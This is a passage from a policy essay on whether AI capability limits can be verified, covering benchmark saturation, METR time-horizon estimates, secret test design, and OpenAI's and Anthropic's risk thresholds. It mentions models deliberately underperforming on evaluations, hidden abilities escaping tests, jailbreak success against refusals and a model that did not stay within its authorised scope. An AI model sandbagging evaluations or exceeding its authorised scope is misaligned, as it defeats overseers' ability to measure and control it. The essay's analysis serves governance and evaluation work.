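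In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its public part contains 731 tasks, and the share solved by the best models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A regulator who had followed OpenAI's advice in February would have needed another benchmark five months later.

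The number of broken tasks is partly a matter of judgement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these in detail and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

If the engineers are right, only 65.9 per cent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14 per cent of the benchmark. Some of these probably had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in only 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, so the model must also have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing or having memorised what the hidden tests required.

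Tests written by experts also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI says faults are now easier to find because AI models can inspect the tasks in detail, so other well-known tests may soon prove to have similar errors.

### Tasks that are too short

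To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14 (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR already described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

For example, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. This was twice the horizon of the previous leader, from two months earlier. But the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the limits of its ability, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress was real or a statistical artefact.

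Only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them raises a model's success rate on that group by 20 percentage points. The suite is a poor basis for enforcing a limit such as the 40 hours in the earlier example, because it has hardly any tasks around that length.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. They give their finding in the title, "AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

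Open-ended tasks should take longer to saturate, partly because developers cannot easily train models on them with automatic checks. But someone has to judge the results, and judges can disagree in ways that automatic scoring avoids. The failure of the AI-designed evaluations suggests that replacement tests will still have to be written by skilled people for now, which makes them slow and expensive to produce.

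### Revisions that break comparison

A repaired or extended test is usually better than the old one, but its scores may mean something different. For version 1.1 of its time-horizon test, METR changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR still shows the original series, which ends in November 2025, next to the current one.

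The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calls the faster estimate of progress the most important news from the revision. METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which is a little more than tripling each year, while the post puts the current pace at about tenfold a year. It also says that growth was slower before 2024, so the new tasks don't explain all of the difference. A government that had planned its inspections around the older figure would have expected far less change in a year than the new one implies.

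In March 2026 METR corrected a flaw in its statistical model, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model with a published horizon of 45 hours could have dropped to 36. If a rule had limited horizons to 40 hours, the developer would have gone from breaking it to complying without changing the model.

Even a benchmark with a fixed set of questions can change when the tester updates the harness. Epoch AI warns in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. It also uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own systems. Its scores from before and after the upgrade are not strictly comparable with each other, or with scores from a laboratory that runs all 500.

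Composite indices have the same problem whenever their owners replace the benchmarks in them. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 61 to 53 between versions, but its rank rose from fourth to joint first. The parties to an agreement therefore could not convert old scores by subtracting eight points from each. To convert a limit from one version to the other, they would need to run several models on both, preferably models that score close to the limit.

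### How fast do tests go out of date?

Early in the deep learning era, benchmarks such as the image collection ImageNet stayed useful for years. El Filali and Bedar say this lifespan is now "compressed to months", and consider a benchmark obsolete at launch if the best model already scores 80 per cent. They advise designers to aim for a starting score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, goes further and suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better.

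Two recent benchmarks went out of date quickly even though the first scores on them were very low. The best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest tier when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, according to an April revision of ARC Prize's paper. By September, Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and nearly 100 per cent with the other harness.

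| Test | Start | Later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Released August 2024 | OpenAI stopped using it, February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6% on the corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
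| METR's task suite, version 1.1 | Released January 2026 | "Nearly saturated", February 2026 | 1 month |

These are some of the most prominent tests in the field, and developers compete to do well on them, so they may go out of date faster than most. About half of the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were not highly saturated. METR's suite also extended an older one, so a month understates how long its tasks were useful. But if each test lasted as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier, a five-year treaty would still need four or five tests in succession.

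Tests may go out of date even faster in future. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the same speed-up applied to a test that would have lasted two years at the old pace, the test would last about 13 months, or between 9 and 16 months across the interval.

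This evidence comes from one company, some of it concerns models that Anthropic has not released, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions. Using benchmark scores to estimate how quickly benchmarks will stop being useful is also somewhat circular, although this matters less for a composite index.

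### When a careful study takes too long

Trials with people go out of date because researchers need months to recruit participants, run the experiment and analyse the results. Hong and colleagues published the 153-person randomised trial of AI help for novices in biology in February 2026, but the trial used AI models from mid-2025.

By the time the trial was published, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Lee roughly indicates how much had changed by citing METR's time horizon estimates of about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These figures are for software tasks and the second is very uncertain, so they don't show that help with biology improved fourfold. But a regulator deciding about a model in February 2026 would have had to extrapolate from the trial.

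The results of the trial by Hong and colleagues still hold for the models and participants it studied. How much a trial tells us about newer models depends on what it finds. If an older model substantially helps novices with a dangerous task, a newer and more capable one probably does too, unless its safeguards are better. We can infer much less about a successor when the older model gives little help. A new trial is therefore more important for a developer who wants to show that a new model is safe than for a critic who wants to show that it is dangerous.

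### Can saturation mean mastery?

If a test is sound, nearly full marks from every leading model can also be good evidence that the models have mastered a skill. Akhtar and colleagues call this saturation a neutral phenomenon, which becomes a problem only when it does not reflect mastery of the task.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, provide some evidence for this. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, and presented each question in 24 ways, for example by paraphrasing it or adding random characters. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave equivalent answers all 24 times. On the easiest dataset, where models judged whether film reviews were positive, they scored 95 to 97 per cent and were consistent on 81 to 94 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been random,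 they would have been consistent on only 33 to 54 per cent.

Across all the datasets, models' scores explained 92.4 per cent of the variation in their consistency. High scores on these tests therefore seem to reflect skills that do not depend on the exact wording of a question. But Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude, and they changed the questions only in harmless ways. A model that can handle a paraphrase may still fail when someone deliberately tries to mislead it.

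A model may also master a test's tasks but do less well at the work they represent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark trend suggests, and that the gap is growing. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that can be checked mechanically, while real work is messier. This is compatible with the evidence on consistency, because a model can be very reliable at well-defined problems and still struggle with a project whose goals keep changing.

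In the hacking agreement, the verifier could still use a saturated test to catch models that scored above the limit of 40, and the owners of similar networks would learn that they needed better defences. But if every new model stole the marked file from all one hundred networks, the models would all get the same score, and the verifier could not tell from it whether any of them could also break into a well-defended power grid.

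## What goes wrong when compliance is judged by such measures?

A limit on capability usually takes the form "no model above level L". In the hacking agreement, L is a score of forty on the hundred networks. The verifier has to decide whether a model is above L, convince a suspicious prover that the decision is right, and repeat both steps for every new model until the agreement ends.

### Uncertainty near the limit

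Suppose the two states also ban any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Whether this model passed would depend on who had the burden of proof, as it would for any limit within that interval. The model would pass if the verifier had to prove a breach, because its true horizon could be as low as 8.5 hours, but fail if the prover had to prove compliance, because it could be as high as 55.

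To see how much this uncertainty matters, one can convert it into months of progress:

months = T × log₂(upper end / lower end)

T is the time it takes the best models' horizon to double, and the logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two ends of the interval. The upper end, 55 hours, is about 6.5 times the lower end, 8.5 hours, which is 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 11 months of progress. If the true horizon was 8.5 hours, developers were still six months away from the 24-hour limit. If it was 55 hours, they had passed the limit nearly five months earlier.

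Both inputs are uncertain, so the calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which makes the upper end especially doubtful. The doubling time of four months comes from Newsroom America's account of METR's original chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for the November update, which would shorten the 11 months to just under 10. METR's older estimate of seven months would lengthen the period to 19 months.

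The best models also keep improving while the parties argue. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, but the states could argue about the result for much longer. If they argued for six months and the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold, enough to go from 8.5 hours to 24. A model that complied when the argument began could therefore have a successor over the limit by the time it ended.

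Other evidence may not settle the matter. The forecasting post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours, and infers that its horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, which would put it over the limit. But a model that succeeds on only 30 per cent of such tasks would complete at least two out of three about a fifth of the time. A government accused on this evidence could reasonably ask for more tasks.

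Measures of other quantities have the same problem. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), METR estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. If a rule applied once progress had doubled in speed, the parties would argue about where in that interval the true rate lay.

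### Proving that an ability is absent

Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. A state that wants to show its model can break into networks only has to let it do so. Harack and colleagues compare this with nuclear weapons, where the established way to prove possession is to detonate one. A limit on capability instead requires the prover to show that its model cannot do something.

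A test that finds no dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model has none. Users often discover new abilities for months after a model's release, so Harack and colleagues treat every evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A prover may also deliberately make its model underperform on the test.

For example, an inspector runs the hacking test on a state's model, which scores 25, well below the limit of 40. Four months later, a student publishes a harness that raises the same model's score to 55. The inspector made no mistake, and the state hasn't changed the model. If the agreement limits what the model can do, the state has been in breach since it finished training the model. If the agreement limits the score in an official inspection, the state has complied throughout, even though anyone with a copy of the model can now use it to break into networks. The second reading is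 fairer to a state that acted in good faith, but the first better serves the agreement's purpose.

More runs would not have revealed the problem. If a model fails on many networks, the verifier can put an upper bound on its success rate, but only for that harness, budget and type of network. To conclude that the model is safe, the verifier needs further assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) first proposed, in *Declare and Justify*, that developers should have to state and defend these assumptions. They list three for tests of an existing model: the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

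The second assumption is strict, because a model's failure on the simulated networks is reassuring only if any model able to attack a real network would also succeed on the simulated ones. Suppose a model is bad at finding flaws in software but good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. If the simulated networks have no employees, the model will fail the test, but it could still get into a real bank's network.

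Tests meant to give early warning need additional assumptions. A developer may test for a weaker ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop training when the weaker one appears. But the weaker ability might not come first, or the dangerous one might follow too soon for anyone to react. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap between the two, or even for showing that there is one.

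They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They say development should stop if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify assumptions about human misuse, because evaluators can put themselves in a criminal's position. They are much more doubtful that developers can justify assumptions about AI systems that act on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no human would consider.

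Publishing the assumptions would make disputes more precise. In the hacking agreement, the prover would have to explain why networks without employees were a fair test, and the verifier could challenge that point. But somebody would still have to judge whether the explanation was good enough, and experts chosen by rival governments may disagree. The rule on stopping is also strict. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who applied the rule literally to high-risk systems might have to stop their development immediately.

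Evaluators can at least state the limits of their work. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) reports that it had access to the model for ten business days, used five tasks to test its capabilities, and did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A regulator who cited the summary as proof of compliance would therefore be misusing it.

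### The problem with secret tests

A prover will want to know what questions a rival verifier is about to ask its model, since hidden questions could be used to probe for military secrets. But if the verifier reveals the questions, the prover can prepare the model for them, and the result will be much less informative.

The verifier could reveal half of the test and keep the other half secret. Suppose it divides the hundred networks at random into two groups of fifty and shows the prover one group a few months before the inspection. The model then breaks into 10 of the networks the prover has seen and 28 of the others. Random division should make the two results similar, but they differ by 36 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The verifier has good evidence that somebody prepared the model for the disclosed networks, and the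 secret half gives a better estimate of the model's ability.

This still requires the prover to run fifty networks it has not seen. Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to reassure it, such as having assessors from a neutral state examine the secret material, or letting the prover check for itself whether the test serves its declared purpose. But the verifier may suspect that the prover's checks are designed to reveal the questions, and want to check them in turn. Harack and colleagues compare this to the old political problem of who watches the watchers, and do not claim to have solved it.

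One of their ideas is for the verifier to commit to a test before it sees how the prover will check it. The verifier would deposit a digital fingerprint of the test, which would reveal any later change. The prover would then reveal its checks, too late for the verifier to tailor the test to get past them. However, each set of checks would work only once, because the verifier could prepare its next test with the old checks in mind. Both sides would therefore have to keep producing new tests and checks.

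The prover could also refuse a particular test. Harack and colleagues expect a state that refuses a clearly harmless test to look guilty, but other states can draw that conclusion only if they can tell the test is harmless. A state that refuses a test with hidden questions may be protecting a military secret or concealing a violation, and other states would struggle to tell which.

Secrecy also limits what the verifier can learn from the result. In one arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe, human assessors work in a closed facility and send out only a yes or a no for each judgement. A score of 38 with a standard error of 5 would be reported as "complies", just as a score of 3 would. The parties could improve on this by allowing a third answer, "too close to call", and agreeing beforehand on what should happen when it is given.

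### Choosing the measure that suits you

Two states that disagree about the number of chips in a building can recount them, but if they disagree about a model's ability, each may be able to cite an accurate result that supports its position.

Suppose an agreement bans models that can do a week of AI research without help. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The verifier could cite this as proof of a breach. The prover could answer that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It could also cite Naam's data on real research at OpenAI, which show that the length of tasks models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. The two states could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether the model can do a week of research.

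A developer's reasons for preferring one measure over another can change. When OpenAI launched Astra, it advertised the higher of the model's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence. If a treaty had banned artificial general intelligence, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to cite the lower score, along with ARC Prize's statement that even a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

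Freedom to choose the measure afterwards can make a rule almost meaningless near the limit. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit, and each of five defensible measures is equally likely to put it above or below. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one puts it below is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. A prover who may choose among the measures can therefore almost always claim compliance, and a verifier with the same choice can almost always claim a breach. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on one measure, or on a fixed way of combining several.

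Even a named measure leaves choices about how to apply it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got results from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. A treaty would also need to set a rule for that, and negotiators are unlikely to foresee every such question.

### When a fixed test drifts

Naming a test in the treaty prevents this kind of argument, but the test then stays the same while computer networks change. Suppose the hundred simulated networks use software from the year the states signed. Three years later, most real networks have repaired the old flaws and have new ones. The verifier tests two models and then, as a check, lets each one attack a hundred current networks whose owners have agreed to it. The figures are invented:

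| Model | Score on the treaty's test | Current networks entered | Result under the limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming assistant | 70 | 2 | Banned |
| Specialist in newer software | 35 | 60 | Allowed |

The programming assistant was trained on a lot of text about the old flaws, which textbooks now cover, but it can hardly break into anything people still use. The treaty bans it anyway, while allowing the specialist, which is more dangerous even though it has learned little about old software.

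Changing the limit would not help, because the assistant scores higher than the specialist, and any limit that bans the specialist also bans the assistant. Lowering the limit to 30 would catch the specialist but still ban the assistant, and raising it to 75 would allow both. The states would have to replace the networks.

Limits on a model's size can also go out of date. Harack and colleagues note that such a limit may need to be lowered if better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, or raised if further research shows that only much larger models are. They recommend provisions for rapid revision. In the hacking agreement, however, at least one state will usually benefit from the outdated test and so have a reason to delay replacing it.

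### How much certainty is enough?

Capability limits are largely unverifiable for models close to the limit, because provers can dispute the result and so the limit does not bind them. But verification in general only has to make cheating not worth the risk. Harack and colleagues quote the American secretary of state George Shultz, who said in 1988 that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification".

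A simple model shows how good the verifier has to be. A state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses P if the verifier finds it guilty. The verifier catches a cheat with probability p and wrongly convicts an honest state with probability f. A state that only cares about these gains and losses will comply if

p > (G + fP)/(G + P)

False accusations weaken deterrence because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If the penalty is three times the gain from cheating and the verifier never convicts an honest state, it must catch more than 25 per cent of cheats to deter cheating. That threshold rises to 32.5 per cent if it wrongly convicts 10 per cent of honest states, and to 47.5 per cent if it wrongly convicts 30 per cent. A test whose results depend on who runs it can therefore do harm by implicating honest states, even if it catches many violations.

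States also care about trust, prestige and domestic politics, which this model leaves out. If a single secret violation could decide a war, G may be so large that even a small chance of success is tempting.

Large violations should be easier to detect than small ones. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was 16 hours, and the lower end of the interval was about half that. If other intervals have the same proportions, the whole interval lies above the 24-hour limit once the estimate reaches about 45 hours. That is a little less than double the limit, so a cheat could explain away slightly under four months of progress as measurement error. A four-month lead might be tempting, but it is much smaller than the lead a state could gain if nobody tested its models.

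This argument works for random error but not for concealment. If a prover has successfully hidden an ability, its model may score low however far it is over the limit. A larger sample does not help against a model built to fail the test, so critics of capability limits have a stronger case here than when they complain about wide intervals.

### What a safety margin costs

The parties can also set the limit well below the level they fear. Harack and colleagues suggest capping model size somewhat below that of the smallest model that could plausibly pose a serious threat. The margin absorbs some of the measurement error, including testers' failure to bring out all of a model's abilities.

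Suppose the states believe that models become dangerous at a horizon of 24 hours. The upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview was about 3.4 times METR's estimate of 16 hours. With that margin of error, the states would have to ban any model with an estimate above 24/3.4, or about 7 hours, to be reasonably sure that no permitted model is above 24 hours. This would have ruled out Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, half the level they fear.

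The margin is 1.8 doublings, so at the four-month pace developers have to stop about seven months earlier than they would with a perfect measure. With a doubling time of seven months, they would have to stop more than a year earlier. Companies lose the income from every harmless model that falls between 7 and 24 hours for as long as the limit stays in place. A state that secretly ignores the margin gains a lead of several months over one that respects it, so a wider margin also makes cheating more attractive.

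A margin can also be too narrow for a sudden jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months' worth of progress in two months, though the post describes its figures as extremely uncertain. At the four-month pace, eight months of progress would be two doublings, or a fourfold increase. A developer whose last model had a permitted horizon of 6 hours could then reach 24 with its next one. If the verifier tests only finished models, it would find out after the dangerous model existed. Harack and colleagues note that some tests can be run on intermediate versions during training, which would let the verifier act earlier.

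### Combining several measures

Wasil and colleagues accept that no single verification method is foolproof and recommend using several, so that the strengths of one can cover the weaknesses of another. Their methods detect forbidden training runs and data centres, but the principle also applies to capability tests.

The benefit depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, two independent checks would both miss a violation only 1 per cent of the time. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that both use a harness too weak to bring out the ability, in which case both will miss it. The chance of a miss is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11 per cent. Adding a third test with the same harness would barely reduce this. The verifier would do better to let outside experts test the model however they choose, or to interview the prover's engineers.

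More tests also produce more false alarms. If two independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10 per cent. It would therefore be sensible to treat a single bad result as a reason for closer inspection, and to require more evidence before declaring a breach.

For rules on a model's behaviour or abilities, Harack and colleagues propose combining three checks. The verifier checks the plan for training the model, then checks proof that the prover followed it, and finally tests the finished model. The first two checks make it harder to hide forbidden training data or submit a different model for inspection, but they don't show what the model can do, because a model may acquire a dangerous ability from harmless data. Harack and colleagues write only that the final tests can "attempt to" prove whether a model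 has a given ability.

They also point out that some rules depend on who is using the model. A security consultant and a criminal may use identical words to ask a model to find a way into the same bank's network. A rule that allows the consultant's request and forbids the criminal's cannot be enforced by testing the model alone, because the verifier would also need to know who sent the request and whether the bank had agreed.

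## How do current laws, company policies and auditors cope?

No treaty yet limits the capabilities of AI models, but AI companies apply their own limits to nearly every major model. The company is then both prover and verifier, because it writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to involve outsiders, but mostly without telling them what to measure.

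### How OpenAI declared a model Critical

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Neither condition contains a score, so somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

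On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had come to this view the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

"Cannot rule out" is a useful standard for a company that wants to be careful, because waiting for proof of danger may mean acting too late. OpenAI took precautions once it could no longer show that Astra was below the level. A false alarm would have meant some weeks of delay.

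Twenty-five days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

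Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra is a dangerous hacking tool, but how it fits OpenAI's wording is less clear. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met, only that its investigation "all together" led to the conclusion. Its summary describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". If an engineer stepped in twice during a week-long attack, the attack would fit the summary but not the condition. OpenAI may well have reached the right answer, but another company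 with the same framework and the same results could have defended a different one.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September despite the designation. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI had to make a second judgement, about whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten of them would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so the actual chance should be lower. But it does not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

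Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can make that decision without defining "reliably", but a regulator deciding whether a competitor's model should also stay unreleased would need a failure rate and a description of the test situations.

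### How Anthropic judged weapons risks

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

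Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. The decision therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's earlier judgement that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company said it held that judgement "with some uncertainty".

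A forum post, *Review of the CB risk determination*, examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises how much depends on subjective grading by a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model of little help, up to 63 per cent of similar experts could still disagree with them (at 95 per cent confidence).

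The reviewers also suspect weak elicitation in one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it. The model had up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The tokens would cost about 50 dollars at Fable 5.1's list price. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They could not tell how much this mattered, and recommend that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

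Both companies had doubts, but OpenAI acted as if Astra might be Critical until it knew more, while Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. This may be because the evidence on Astra was stronger. But two companies with equal doubts could still reach opposite results if they chose different defaults, and a law that relied on their declarations would treat them differently.

The CB-2 threshold had also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, records that the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model that sped up a team of competent chemists, but could not replace a leading one, might have met the threshold before and probably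 would not now.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says in its list of versions that the purpose is to track the threat better. The change took effect on 26 May 2026, two days before the company published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders can no longer read "CB-2 not reached" in June as the same finding it was in April, although improving a definition is not improper, and replacing scarce experts may be the step that matters most.

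### Measuring AI's share of AI research

For research on AI itself, Anthropic comes closer to using a number. It reports that its internal measures of Opus 5.5 do not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Applying "sustained" and "AI-attributable" still requires judgement. If a laboratory's progress ran at 2.2 times its old rate for three months, while it also hired more researchers and bought more chips, someone would have to decide whether three months is "sustained" and how much of the increase came from AI. METR's November estimate of a related speed-up had an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

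Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the prover is using its own product to measure that product's capabilities. If a newer Claude counts more work as "led" than an older one would, switching the rater would raise the index even if nobody at the company worked differently. To check the ratings, people could rate a random sample of the same work, and Anthropic could use one fixed model to re-rate both months.

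People are not always better raters. In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used its models to conclude that the risk from automated research was acceptable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. The reviewers considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. This criticism does not mean that the conclusion was false. By August Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows.

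### When a company rewrites its own standard

Both of Anthropic's changed thresholds belong to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. The largest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic also turned some requirements, including a high standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

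Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a careful company that falls behind loses its influence on safety. This is a serious argument, and another example of the prisoner's dilemma. But it also means that the old commitment was weakest in the situation it was written for, when stopping would be expensive. In its place, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports with an overall assessment of danger, and a list of non-binding safety goals. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, although it noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

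Further versions followed on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, making five versions in under five months. Some changes strengthened outside checks. One of the April versions, for example, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of Anthropic's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Frequent revision also keeps a policy from going out of date. But a verifier who checks a company against its own policy must first establish which version applied at the time, and the company can change the policy before a model would fail it.

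Anthropic's risk ratings also change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards that had been open when it published its February Risk Report. The company corrected its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". In its August Risk Report, it made the same change to its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, because incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but an outsider cannot check a change from "very low" to "low" without knowing what probability each rating stands for.

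### What the new laws ask for

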